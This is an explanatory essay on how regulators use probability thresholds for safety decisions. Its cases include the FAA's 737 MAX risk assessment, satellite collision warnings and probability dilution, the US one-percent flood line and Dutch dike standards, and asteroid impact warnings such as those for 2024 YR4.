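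The National Academies' reviewers could not examine the December 2018 assessment directly, because the FAA declined to discuss it with them. They found that the method compared only a point estimate with each guideline and ignored the estimate's uncertainty. The guidelines had not changed since 2011 and drew on American accident rates from 2002 to 2006. Retirements had left the FAA with one recognised expert in the method.

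The review made 13 recommendations, including that the FAA measure how flight crews, cabin crews and maintenance workers perform under a wide range of conditions, account for uncertainty in the inputs, train more experts and have independent reviewers check important assessments. It also recommended comparing the whole range of an estimate with the guideline. Under the National Academies guidance, the FAA would accept a risk if the whole range is below the guideline and reject it if the whole range is above. A range that straddles the guideline does not support a clear decision. For the 737 MAX, crew failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 give between 0.2 and 20 expected deaths before the fix, which straddles the guideline of three.

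The reviewers suggested the nuclear regulator's probabilistic methods as a model. Those methods are more thorough, but analysts using them at Davis-Besse still left out the corrosion that nearly breached the reactor.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA had broadly followed its own process after the crashes, but still lacked data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. HSToday reports that the FAA agreed to all seven of the inspector general's recommendations, including to document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet and to check whether its numerical guidelines still met its needs.

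The draft revision of the handbook lowers the guideline for the period before the initial fix from three expected deaths to one when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight. This change would have mattered in 2018, because the apparent estimate of 2.01 would have exceeded the new guideline. The 737 MAX would have met it only if crews failed less than about 0.5% of the time.

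In the same draft, the FAA says its guidelines "are not risk thresholds that limit or compel safety action", although risk should normally be the main consideration. Under the accompanying draft policy, *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, the agency can issue a directive before anyone has calculated the risk. The FAA has also tightened its design rules, which since 2024 have explicitly required that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable. A manufacturer can still avoid this rule if it wrongly classifies a failure as less than catastrophic.

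### Groundings that followed an event

The FAA acted faster in 2024, without waiting for a forecast. On 5 January, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The next day, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until airlines had inspected them. The first aircraft returned to service within three weeks. Investigators found that the bolts meant to secure the panel had been missing.

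On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo plane lost its left engine during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed, killing its three crew members and others on the ground. Three days later, UPS and FedEx stopped flying their MD-11s on Boeing's recommendation. The next day, the FAA prohibited MD-11 flights until operators had inspected the aircraft and made any necessary repairs. It soon extended the order to the DC-10, an older aircraft of similar design. Investigators later reported fatigue cracks in the structure that had attached the engine to the wing.

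Both orders were based on the judgment that other aircraft might have the same defect, not on an estimate of how often crews would handle it. Whether an event happened is much harder to dispute than how likely it is. If the FAA had grounded the 737 MAX after Lion Air until it had evidence that ordinary crews could handle an MCAS failure, the 1-in-100 assumption would have had to pass a test before passengers depended on it.

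An event-based rule takes effect only after something has gone wrong, though, and somebody must still decide which events point to a shared defect, since grounding every type of aircraft after every accident would cause enormous disruption for little benefit. The break-even probability also depends on how long the grounding lasts. It was much lower in 2024 than in 2018, because inspecting a panel took hours per aircraft while redesigning MCAS took months at best, and this made the FAA's decision easier.

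## Satellite collision warnings and the effect of poor data

Satellite operators compare a probability with a fixed threshold far more often than aviation regulators do. They commonly move a satellite when its chance of hitting another object on a particular pass is above one in 10,000, though some are much more cautious. In the six months to May 2026, SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres to avoid collisions.

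At Davis-Besse and in the 737 MAX assessment, analysts underestimated a risk because they left something out or trusted a doubtful assumption. Poor tracking data alone can give a satellite operator a reassuringly low collision probability, even when the calculation is correct.

### From two positions to a probability

The US Space Force catalogues objects in orbit and predicts close passes between them, usually about a week ahead. Operators once judged these passes by the predicted miss distance alone. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) reports that this caused so many false alarms that operators assessed collision risk only in special circumstances. A predicted miss of 200 metres is safe if both positions are accurate to a few metres, but not if either could be wrong by 200 metres. In 1992, Space Shuttle researchers published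 a way to calculate collision probability that accounts for this uncertainty.

The software combines the uncertainties in the two positions into one and works out how likely the true miss distance is to be smaller than the combined radius of the objects. Suppose that the combined uncertainty is a bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ, in both directions across the path, and that the estimated miss distance is d. The probability per square metre that the objects are really on a direct collision course is then (1/2πσ²)·exp(−d²/2σ²). They collide if the true miss falls anywhere in a circle of radius R, which has an area of πR². If the circle is small compared with σ, multiplying the two gives:

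P ≈ (R²/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

The table applies this formula to a pass with a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated miss of 200 metres.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Collision probability | Above 1 in 10,000? | Direct hits that would exceed 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 7 in a million | No | 99.5% |
| 141 m | 920 in a million | Yes | 96% |
| 500 m | 185 in a million | Yes | 50% |
| 2,000 m | 12 in a million | No | None |

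The estimate is low when σ is 50 metres because the operator can be fairly sure that the objects will miss. It is also low when σ is 2,000 metres, because the objects could be almost anywhere within several kilometres and would collide in only a tiny part of that area. The estimate peaks when σ is d/√2, or 141 metres, and researchers call the fall beyond this peak "probability dilution".

Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, compare estimating the risk of a satellite collision to judging whether two cars in a large car park are side by side. If you know that they are at opposite ends, you can be sure they are not. If you know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are still unlikely to be side by side, but you don't know where either one is.

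The last column of the table shows how often the estimated probability would exceed the threshold if the objects were heading for a direct hit. Hejduk and Snow describe this test, which Sweetser and colleagues proposed. Tracking errors make the estimated miss distance vary, and if the uncertainty is equal in both directions, the share of direct hits with an estimated probability above a threshold T is 1 − 2σ²T/R². With a threshold of one in 10,000 and objects of this size, that share reaches zero when σ is about 707 metres. When σ is larger, even an estimated miss distance of zero gives a probability below the threshold.

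### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019), in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, showed that dilution is a special case of a wider problem. Their theorem applies to any method that uses data to spread probability over the possible values of an unknown quantity, such as a distance. For any confidence level below 100% and any frequency below 100%, there is some false statement to which the method gives at least that much confidence at least that often.

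The proof works by shrinking a region around the true value until the method almost always gives that region almost no probability. The method then almost always gives nearly full confidence to the false statement that the true value lies outside the region.

Many such false statements don't matter in practice, because nobody would ask about an arbitrary tiny region. But "these satellites will miss each other" has the same form, since it covers every possible position except a small circle. If the satellites are in fact going to collide, poor enough data will make an operator almost certain that they won't.

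This is a serious problem for a permission limit. If an operator may stay on course whenever the estimate is below one in 10,000, it could do so at σ = 2,000 metres. It would lose that permission if better tracking cut σ to 141 metres without changing the estimated miss, so it has a reason not to pay for better tracking. An action trigger misses the same collisions, but it does not require anyone to treat a low estimate as proof of safety. Hejduk and colleagues, who work on NASA's collision-avoidance programme, call a pass "safe" only when the estimate is low and the data are good. When the estimate is low and diluted, they reach "no conclusion".

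### Is the low estimate wrong?

A participant in the online discussion *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* suggested that false confidence is not a problem and that ordinary probability is enough for avoiding satellite collisions. A good argument for this view is that the estimated probability is calibrated if objects pass each other at all sorts of distances. Of a million passes with an estimated miss of 200 metres and a σ of 2,000 metres, about 12 would then end in a collision, as the formula predicts.

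Balch and colleagues look at a different frequency, how often the method gives a warning when a collision is really coming. At σ = 2,000 metres, it never does. Both claims are true. For an operator who has to decide now and cannot learn more, 12 in a million is the right number to put into the break-even formula, but it can't be used to judge whether anyone has shown the pass to be safe. Ordinary probability also supports getting more data, because extra tracking will usually rule out a collision and occasionally reveal one in time to move the satellite.

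Some Bayesians blame the starting assumptions instead. The usual formula treats every relative position as equally likely before the tracking data arrive. In *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities is that they tend to be too strong* (2015), the statistician Andrew Gelman criticises such flat assumptions in general. They can turn a result one standard error from zero, which chance alone could easily produce, into 83% certainty about the direction of an effect. More realistic assumptions would hardly help here, because nearly all passes miss by a wide margin and an operator who took this into account would be no more worried.

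Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, proposed instead calculating how often tracking would show a miss at least as large as the observed one if the objects were really about to touch. For the 200-metre pass, this is about 0.04% at σ = 50 metres, which is good evidence against a collision. At 2,000 metres it is over 99%, which is almost no evidence against one. In their simulations of two satellites just barely on a collision course, the standard method gave higher confidence in a miss as the data got worse. Their alternative gave more than 95% confidence in a miss only 5% of the time, however poor the data.

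In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* (2021), Martin, Balch and Ferson objected that the theorem applies to this method too. If the true distance is 2, for example, the method can give high confidence to the false statement that the distance is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. But they accepted that operators only need to know whether the distance is below a single value, and the method is reliable for that question. Its practical drawback is that an operator who demanded strong evidence of a miss would have to move the satellite for almost every poorly tracked object that came near.

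### Acting on the worst plausible uncertainty

In 2005, Salvatore Alfano proposed a less drastic remedy, which is to use the highest probability that any smaller uncertainty would give. For a diluted pass, this maximum is R²/(e·d²), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the effectiveness in the break-even formula. For the 200-metre pass, the maximum is 920 in a million however poor the tracking is, so the operator would move the satellite. With a radius of 10 metres, the maximum exceeds one in 10,000 for any diluted pass with an estimated miss of less than about 600 metres.

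Balch and colleagues suggested a stricter rule, under which operators prevent any overlap between the regions where each object could plausibly be. Hejduk and Snow tested approximations of both remedies on records from 28 satellites between October 2018 and December 2023. This table gives the number of passes per satellite per year that would require action, as judged two days before the pass.

| Rule | Orbits at 600–800 km | Orbits at 350–500 km |
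|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability above 1 in 10,000 | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| Extra passes where only the maximum is above 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Overlap with the region of plausible positions | 84 | 242 |

Using the maximum would increase the workload by 40% to 80%, which Hejduk and Snow thought operators could probably handle. The overlap rule would require a manoeuvre every day or two in the lower orbits, which they judged unworkable. Satcat's *Pc Dilution*, the documentation for a commercial warning service, describes a compromise in which operators see the maximum next to the ordinary estimate whenever a pass is diluted.

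The maximum is not a true upper bound, because it is calculated on the assumption that better tracking would shrink the uncertainty without changing the estimated miss distance. New data usually change both.

### Requiring good data before using the threshold

NASA (2026) advises operators to check whether the data are good enough to act on before they respond to a high estimate of collision risk. The data usually fail this check if, for instance, the prediction covers a longer period than the tracking it is based on. The operator then has no basis for a manoeuvre, and moving might make a collision more likely.

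Under this condition, poor data lead to inaction. Hejduk and colleagues defend this by presuming that the objects will miss, so a manoeuvre requires evidence of danger. Other researchers would presume a collision until the data rule it out. A permission limit has to presume danger in the same way, so an operator with poor data should not get permission.

One reason for NASA's presumption is that a manoeuvre can go wrong, for example if a thruster sticks. A scientific satellite also loses observing time when it moves. Moving also helps less when the data are poor. NASA recommends reducing the collision probability to about 3 in a million. For the pass in the example, this means increasing the estimated miss distance to about 520 metres if σ is 141 metres, but to 3.3 kilometres if σ is 2,000 metres.

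Hejduk and colleagues also argue that operators already accept far greater risks from debris too small to track. They estimate that about 95% of potentially fatal collisions are unforeseeable. This argument is weaker because the danger from untracked debris is the same whether or not the operator dodges a tracked object, so it does not make a manoeuvre less worthwhile.

Waiting is often the best response to poor data. Uncertainty normally shrinks as the pass approaches, and the estimated collision probability tends to rise to a peak and then drop sharply, as impact estimates often do for asteroids. But a later manoeuvre has to be larger, and the operator must eventually decide with the data available.

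NASA also recommends a manoeuvre whenever the predicted miss distance is smaller than the combined radius of the two objects, regardless of σ or the calculated probability. This rule covers a predicted direct hit even when poor data have lowered its probability to below one in 10,000, but it does not cover a real direct hit if the data predict a miss of 200 metres.

### One in 10,000 or 3 in 10 million

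NASA revised its handbook in August 2026 and kept the threshold at one in 10,000, which it describes as a sustainable balance between safety and disruption to missions. Cautious operators may choose one in 100,000. The right threshold depends partly on how many close passes an operator can handle. For operators with too many, NASA suggests a threshold ten times higher for collisions that would create little debris. This fits the break-even rule because the loss would be smaller.

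Newman (2025) explains in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment* that NASA and the Defense Department can get different risk estimates for the same pass because they use different data, and that neither estimate is wrong. If the estimates are near the threshold, one agency's could therefore be above it and the other's below.

SpaceX (2026) told the US Federal Communications Commission that its satellites now move when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold about 330 times stricter than the usual one. The company also moves satellites in response to some miss distances. Its older satellites averaged about 36 manoeuvres a year each, and its newer ones about 46.

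Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* reports that Starlink's avoidance manoeuvres rose from 50,666 in one half-year to 144,404 in the next, which ended in May 2025. De Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring. The increase therefore doesn't measure how much more dangerous the orbits have become. The total was 148,696 in the following half-year and then rose to 207,152.

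Almost all of these manoeuvres were unnecessary in hindsight. If every pass had been exactly at SpaceX's threshold, the 207,152 manoeuvres would have prevented about 0.06 collisions on average. At that probability, the break-even rule justifies spending at most $30 to avoid a $100 million loss, compared with $10,000 at a probability of one in 10,000. Manoeuvres use fuel and shorten a satellite's life, and SpaceX describes their cost as considerable.

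The stricter threshold makes more sense for a large fleet. SpaceX has more than 9,000 satellites, and debris from one collision could endanger many of the others. Small risks also add up across the fleet. If each of 9,000 satellites ignored one pass a year with a collision probability just under one in 10,000, SpaceX should expect nearly one collision a year. At 3 in 10 million, it should expect one about every 370 years. Large fleets can also automate their manoeuvres, and moving one satellite among thousands presumably interrupts the service less than moving a telescope interrupts its observations.

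A low threshold also compensates for imprecise data. When σ is 2,000 metres, a threshold of one in 10,000 catches no direct hits in the example, but SpaceX's threshold would catch about 98%. An operator that can tolerate many unnecessary manoeuvres therefore depends less on good tracking.

SpaceX's threshold still relies on other operators being honest about their uncertainty. SpaceX complains that some publish implausible paths for their satellites or claim more accuracy than they have. If the stated σ were 50 metres but the true σ were 141 metres, the usual threshold would catch only about 48% of direct hits instead of 96%, and SpaceX's would catch about 75% instead of nearly all. Alfano's maximum would not reliably correct this, because a pass with an understated σ may not look diluted.

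## The one percent flood line in the United States

American flood regulators apply their risk threshold when they draw a flood map, which can stand for decades. Land with at least a 1% chance of flooding in any given year falls inside a Special Flood Hazard Area, or flood zone. Anyone who builds or substantially improves a house there must put its lowest floor above the level water would reach in a flood of that probability. Owners with federally backed mortgages must also buy flood insurance. Neither federal requirement applies outside the zone, which contains about 6% of American properties, according to *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* (Ostriker and Russo, 2022).

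The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) draws the maps and runs the National Flood Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1968.

### Where the 1% came from

The 1968 law left the threshold to the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which paid for a three-day seminar of about 50 researchers at the University of Chicago that December. Michael Robinson, a FEMA official, describes how the threshold was chosen in the ASFPM Foundation's *Reducing Flood Losses* (2004), a collection of papers for a meeting of flood experts. A working group spent about a day and a half on the question and recommended the "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Nick Lally later described it as a compromise that everyone present could support. Nobody attempted an economic analysis, because there was no time.

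Two other contributors to the collection explain the number less formally. Richard Krimm, a former flood insurance official, describes it as a compromise between the 500-year flood and a 50-year or smaller one. John Sheaffer recalls that there were no data on 100-year floods, but the term had "a nice sound".

By the early 1960s, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and flood-control agency, had already agreed to use the one percent flood, or 100-year flood, when advising towns. The US Geological Survey preferred the 50-year flood, because describing a 100-year flood meant extrapolating beyond the available records.

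The 1% flood became the basis for the programme's building rules in 1971, and towns opposed it in the Senate two years later. Savannah, Georgia, testified that floods had cost it only $10 million since 1900, while meeting the standard would cost $100 million to $700 million. This comparison was weaker than it looked, because a place with a 1% yearly risk has about a 48% chance of going 73 years without such a flood. But the federal agencies had no cost-benefit analysis to offer in response. They argued that the standard balanced economic development against protection, and the Senate committee found it reasonable. *Moving Beyond the 100-Year Flood* quotes the official description of the standard as "a reasonable compromise".

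In 1977 President Carter extended the 1% standard to federal projects. The accompanying guidelines introduced protection against the 500-year flood for hospitals, emergency services and other places where even a slight chance of flooding would be too great. This fits the break-even rule, since a flooded hospital is a larger loss than a flooded house. When the Reagan administration ordered a review of the standard in the early 1980s, most of the 105 comments FEMA received supported keeping it. FEMA again did not try to compare the standard's costs and benefits.

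### What 1% a year adds up to

A 30-year mortgage exposes a house to the risk 30 times. The chance of avoiding a flood in one year is 0.99, so the chance of avoiding one for 30 years is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The chance of at least one flood is therefore

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

For any yearly probability p and any number of years n, the formula is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The same formula works for other repeated risks, such as those from successive releases of AI systems. This table applies it to floods.

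| Chance per year | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% ("500-year flood") | 2% | 6% | 13% |
| 1% ("100-year flood") | 10% | 26% | 51% |
| 2% ("50-year flood") | 18% | 45% | 76% |
| 5% ("20-year flood") | 40% | 79% | 97% |

These figures assume that the yearly probability stays the same and that floods in different years are independent. If wet years cluster, the chance of at least one flood is somewhat lower than the formula gives, but the chance of several is higher. If the probability changes from year to year, the chance of at least one flood is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a house whose yearly risk climbs steadily from 1% to 2% over the mortgage, that chance is about 36%.

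The 1% is the yearly risk at the outer edge of the zone. Rutherford Platt, a geographer who contributed to the 2004 collection, points out that the risk rises towards the water and that the official maps do not show this increase. A house by the river might have a 5% yearly risk but the same insurance requirement as a house at the edge.

The exposure period also affects whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose raising a new house costs $20,000 and would prevent $100,000 of damage in a flood. If the benefit lasted only one year, the break-even flood probability would be 20%. Over 30 years, ignoring interest and repeated floods, it is about 20,000/(30 × 100,000), or 0.67% a year. A 1% threshold is therefore plausible for this house, but it would be too low if raising the house cost $60,000.

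### How people behave at the line

A house with a 1.1% yearly risk has a 28% chance of flooding over 30 years, and one with a 0.9% risk has a 24% chance. The federal rules apply only to the first house.

Ostriker and Russo used this sudden change to measure the rules' effects. They digitised the first flood maps of parts of 11 Florida counties, drawn around 1980, and compared land just inside the original lines with land just outside. The early maps were crude and owners had little influence over them, so the two sides should otherwise have been similar. Today there is 9% less development just inside the line. The rules also added 27 percentage points to the share of new houses that are elevated.

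The difference in construction between the two sides of the line can exaggerate the benefit of the rules. When a developer builds a house just outside the line instead of just inside, the count falls on one side and rises on the other, but the house's flood risk barely changes. To estimate the total effect, Ostriker and Russo built a model of the housing market, in which the rules cut expected flood damage by 60%. A quarter of that reduction came from moving construction to safer places, and the rest came from elevating the houses that developers still built in the zone. In a summary for LSE, they estimated that the rules reduced new floodplain development by almost a fifth over 40 years.

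Florida is an unusual place to study. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that most American towns have built little or nothing in flood-prone areas this century, and that Florida and Louisiana account for the vast majority of floodplain construction.

Insurance coverage changes even more sharply at the line. About 50% of homeowners inside the zone have flood insurance, compared with 2% outside. The rate inside is low for a legal requirement, partly because the requirement is loosely enforced and partly because it applies only to some mortgages. The rate outside suggests that many people assume they face no flood risk if they aren't required to buy insurance, although the average risk there is also lower.

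Buyers also respond to labels that carry no legal obligation. First Street, a company that models climate risk, grades the flood risk of individual homes, and property websites show the grades. Billings, Calder-Wang and Liu compared homes on either side of the cut-offs and found that those labelled "extreme" sold for 3.3% less than those labelled "severe".

### Damage outside the zone

In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey dropped 26 to 47 inches of rain on Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston. The storm damaged more than 204,000 homes and apartment buildings in the county, almost three-quarters of them outside the 1% zone (Society of Environmental Journalists, *Most Homes Damaged By Harvey Were Outside Flood Plain, Data Show*). The county's flood control district counted 154,170 flooded homes (Community Impact, 2018), so the share outside the zone may depend on what one counts.

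Hurricane Harvey's flooding was far bigger than a 1% flood, so it should have spread beyond the line even if the map were perfect. The share of damage outside the zone also depends on how many homes stand outside it. If ten times as many homes stand outside as inside, and each is only a fifth as likely to flood, two-thirds of the flooded homes will be outside.

Smaller storms are therefore better evidence of the maps' accuracy. More than 55% of the homes damaged in a 2016 storm were outside even the 0.2% zone, as were more than a third of those damaged in 2015. Harris County Flood Control District's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* offers a partial explanation, which is that engineers had studied only about 1,300 of the county's more than 2,500 miles of waterways to identify floodplains. A house beside an unstudied waterway could therefore be in an unmapped floodplain. In 2001, 65%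 of the area that Tropical Storm Allison flooded in the county was unmapped.

The damage outside the line falls mostly on people without flood insurance. If three-quarters of damaged homes are outside the line and owners buy flood insurance as often as Ostriker and Russo report, only about one damaged home in seven is insured against flooding.

### Maps that fall behind

FEMA is supposed to update its maps every five years, but in 2017 more than half were older than that. New roofs and parking lots send more water into rivers, and a warming climate brings heavier rain. The threshold is still 1%, but land just outside an old line may now have a 2% risk of flooding each year.

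FEMA's maps also focus on large rivers and coastal storm surges, and leave out much of the flooding that heavy rain causes along small streams. First Street includes this flooding and estimates that twice as many Americans live with a serious flood risk as FEMA's maps imply, according to WBHM's *Camp Mystic asked to remove buildings from government flood maps despite risk*. First Street's figure also comes from a model, but one would expect a higher estimate after adding a source of flooding. Insurance Business' *Flood insurance is vanishing where the water is rising fastest* (2026) reports that properties at severe risk outnumber federal flood policies by more than three to one, and that the gap is widest in poorer inland communities that FEMA's maps miss.

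### The appeals over Camp Mystic

Owners can ask FEMA to remove a building from the mapped flood zone by showing that it stands higher than the agency thought, or by raising the ground with soil. Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River in Texas, made such requests repeatedly. Before dawn on 4 July 2025, a flood swept through the camp, killing 27 campers and counsellors and its owner, Dick Eastland.

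Foley, Keller and Mustian (2025), in *Camp Mystic appealed to remove buildings from FEMA's 100-year flood map*, found from records that FEMA put the camp in the flood zone in 2011. After an appeal, FEMA removed 15 buildings from the zone in 2013, all at the original riverside site, which the 2025 flood devastated. In 2019 and 2020 it removed 15 more at a newer site nearby, which suffered less damage. By the camp's own revised calculations, some of the exempted buildings were within two feet of the floodplain. Sarah Pralle, a political scientist who reviewed the amendments, said this left almost no margin for error.

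It is much less clear that the amendments contributed to the deaths. The flood far exceeded a 1% event, and Chris Steubing, who heads an association of Texas floodplain managers, said that buildings two or three feet higher might still have been destroyed. Being on the map would not have closed the old cabins either. MPR News (2025) reported that at least eight buildings, including four cabins for younger girls, were inside the floodway, the part of the floodplain where FEMA expects the water to move fastest. FEMA strictly limits development there, but many of the cabins may date back nearly a century. The conclusions in the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) concern the camp's emergency plans, preparations and failure to evacuate in time, and the chaotic response afterwards.

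The 1% line was a poor guide to whether children should sleep by the river, because it depends only on the chance of flooding, not on how many people would be in a building or whether they could get out at night.

Pralle found that FEMA approves about 90% of requests to amend its flood maps. Many of these amendments may be right, since the early maps relied on land elevations that could be wrong by metres, and Steubing defends the process as a way to make maps more accurate. But owners whose houses are wrongly left outside the zone have a reason not to report the mistake, so even if FEMA decides every appeal correctly, the remaining errors will increasingly be ones that understate the risk.

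Pralle and Devin Lea studied more than 20,000 buildings removed from the maps and found that removals were more common where property was expensive, buildings were newer and more residents were white. In *The Shape of Regulation*, Ostriker and Russo (2025) looked for the effect of such changes on the outlines of Florida's flood zones. They divided each zone's area by the area of the smallest shape without dents or holes containing it, so a low ratio means a ragged zone. Around 1980, raggedness was not linked to development. By 2017 the zones had become more ragged, especially in built-up places, and the change was not correlated with flood risk. In Miami-Dade County, it was also not correlated with changes in land height, which suggests that owners were not generally escaping the zone by raising their plots. Ostriker and Russo caution that some changes could still reflect better information,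 and 80% of the land kept its original status throughout.

### The case for keeping the line

FEMA uses the same 1% threshold to draw maps, set building rules and decide who must buy insurance. A builder can look up the required height and an inspector can measure the floor. Francis Reilly, who worked on the programme for 20 years, wrote in the 2004 collection that courts had consistently upheld the rules. He also estimated that under a looser 2% standard, the average premium in ordinary flood zones would have been over $600 a year instead of about $325. Premiums would presumably have been higher because people would have built lower and been flooded more often. Reilly doubted that Congress would have required people to buy insurance at that price.

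Hurricane Harvey provided some evidence that the building rule works where builders follow it. Houston's standard at the time was one foot above the 1% flood level. The city examined more than 31,800 damaged houses in its floodplains and found that about half would have stayed dry if they had met that standard, according to Insurance Journal's *Houston Considering New Floodplain Rules after Harvey* (2018). The city left out about a third of the flooded houses for lack of data. The mayor proposed requiring new houses to stand two feet above the 0.2% flood level instead.

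Ostriker and Russo mainly criticize the use of one line for very different places. In relatively safe parts of the zone, raising a house costs more than the damage it prevents, while the riskiest parts need stronger rules. They estimate that the Florida rules achieved at best about a tenth of the possible net benefit, despite the large fall in damage. A tax equal to each house's expected flood cost to society would do better by more than $2,700 per new house.

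A tax proportional to flood risk would need a separate estimate for every property, and owners would dispute those too, but owners near the 1% line would have less to gain than they do now. Reducing an estimate from 1.1% to 0.9% would save an owner about 18% of the tax, whereas the same change now removes the whole obligation.

### The Dutch calculation

The Netherlands based its number on the economic analysis that the Chicago group did not have time to do. In February 1953 a storm flooded more than 150,000 hectares of the country and killed over 1,800 people. According to TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example*, engineers had until then strengthened dikes largely from practical experience, without a specified level of safety. The mathematician David van Dantzig joined the government committee that studied what to do next, and in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956)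 he asked how high a dike should be.

His model assumes that each extra metre of dike cuts the yearly chance of a flood by the same proportion. If the chance is now p₀, raising the dike by X metres reduces it to

p = p₀ · exp(−αX)

where α measures how quickly the chance falls. In a simplified version, each extra metre costs k, a flood causes a loss of V, and money has a yearly discount rate of δ. The present value of all future expected losses is then pV/δ. A little more height reduces this by αpV/δ per metre, so raising the dike is worthwhile until that saving equals k. The best flood probability is therefore

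**p = δk/(αV)**

The best flood probability is a break-even probability, with the cost of protection in the numerator and the loss in the denominator. Suppose that a metre of dike costs €100 million and cuts the flood probability tenfold (α = 2.3), and that the discount rate is 3%. The best probability is then about 1 in 15,000 a year for a city that would lose €20 billion, and about 1 in 150 for farmland that would lose €200 million. A standard of 1 in 100 would be nearly right for the farmland but about 150 times too lax for the city.

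In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, the economist Carel Eijgenraam called van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" because it returns to the same flood probability after every investment. As a country grows richer, a flood destroys more, so the acceptable probability should fall. Eijgenraam's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* instead proposes keeping the expected yearly loss within a constant range.

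Since 2017 the Dutch standards have differed by dike section, so they can be stricter where a flood would do more harm. This fits the break-even rule better than a single national number does, but the estimates are still uncertain. Van Dantzig considered only water flowing over the top of a dike, and dikes can also fail in other ways. The 1953 flood is an outlier on his graph of high tides, which is reproduced in CEVE 421/521's *Optimal Static Decisions*.

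### The American standard in late 2026

The 1% line still determines where the federal building and insurance requirements apply. Premiums have been tailored more closely to each property since 2021, so the owners of two houses in the same zone can pay quite different amounts. The insurance programme depends on short-term renewals by Congress. The latest renewal, part of a stopgap funding law, runs until 11 December 2026, according to NAHB's *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026).

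## Warnings issued at about one percent for an asteroid and for earthquakes

The flood line on an American map can stay in place for decades, whereas astronomers may revise an asteroid's impact probability every day, and Japan's earthquake advisories expire after a week. Asteroid and earthquake warnings can both be issued when the probability of the event is only about 1%, so nearly all of them should turn out to be false alarms. That is tolerable because the warnings call for very little action at first.

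### Three thresholds for asteroids

Two international groups, which a United Nations committee endorsed in 2013, share the work of dealing with asteroid threats. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) coordinates observatories and orbit analysts. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that might have to deflect an asteroid. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) bases its thresholds on the probability of impact, the asteroid's size and the time left before impact.

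| Response | Probability of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | over 1% | over 10 m | any |
| Space agencies start planning missions | over 1% | over 50 m | within 50 years |
| Civil authorities start planning on the ground | over 10% | over 20 m | within 20 years |

The groups called the 1% threshold a compromise between alarming people too much and warning them too late. They also wanted a number that individuals and governments could understand, and thought a warning would show that the network was working. They did not calculate what a warning would cost or save.

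Space agencies start at a lower probability than civil authorities because a mission can need decades of notice, while emergency planners can do little until analysts know which regions are in the asteroid's path. The 20-metre limit is low because an asteroid about 18 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured more than 1,500 people.

### The two months of 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a survey telescope in Chile detected an asteroid that had passed the Earth two days earlier. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4. They initially estimated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA. The asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres across, and one at the larger end of that range could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away.

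The estimate rose through January. On about 21 January NASA's analysts put it at 0.5%, the European Space Agency's at 0.99% and an Italian centre's at 0.89%. The three teams met to compare their data. According to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, a set of slides by NASA's lead analyst for the asteroid (Farnocchia, 2025), the teams decided that minor differences were acceptable but that "1% should be crossed at the same time". All three estimates passed 1% on 27 January.

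This spared the public a confusing disagreement, and the teams kept their separate methods. But it also shows that a threshold can influence the estimates people compare with it. That did no harm here, because the possible impact was almost eight years away and a few days made no difference. It would be more worrying if a costly shutdown depended on which team's estimate reached the threshold first.

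Two days later IAWN issued its first formal warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which gave a probability of 1.3%. The network expected the estimate to fall back below 1% but said it could also climb to "a couple tens of percent". At a meeting on 4 February, it decided to send the next notice if the estimate passed 10%, if it dropped below 1%, or when the asteroid faded from view in about April (minutes published in IAWN, 2025).

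The space agencies did not start planning missions, although the probability was above their threshold and the asteroid was probably about 60 metres across. ESA (2025), the European agency, explained that the asteroid was very close to the limits for both size and probability, so SMPAG would wait until late April or early May. Borzych described the thresholds as guidance and thought waiting would lose little time. That may underestimate the effect of the delay. NASA engineers later found that a reconnaissance spacecraft would ideally have launched in December 2025 and that nobody could currently prepare one that quickly, so the three months would have mattered if the danger had persisted.

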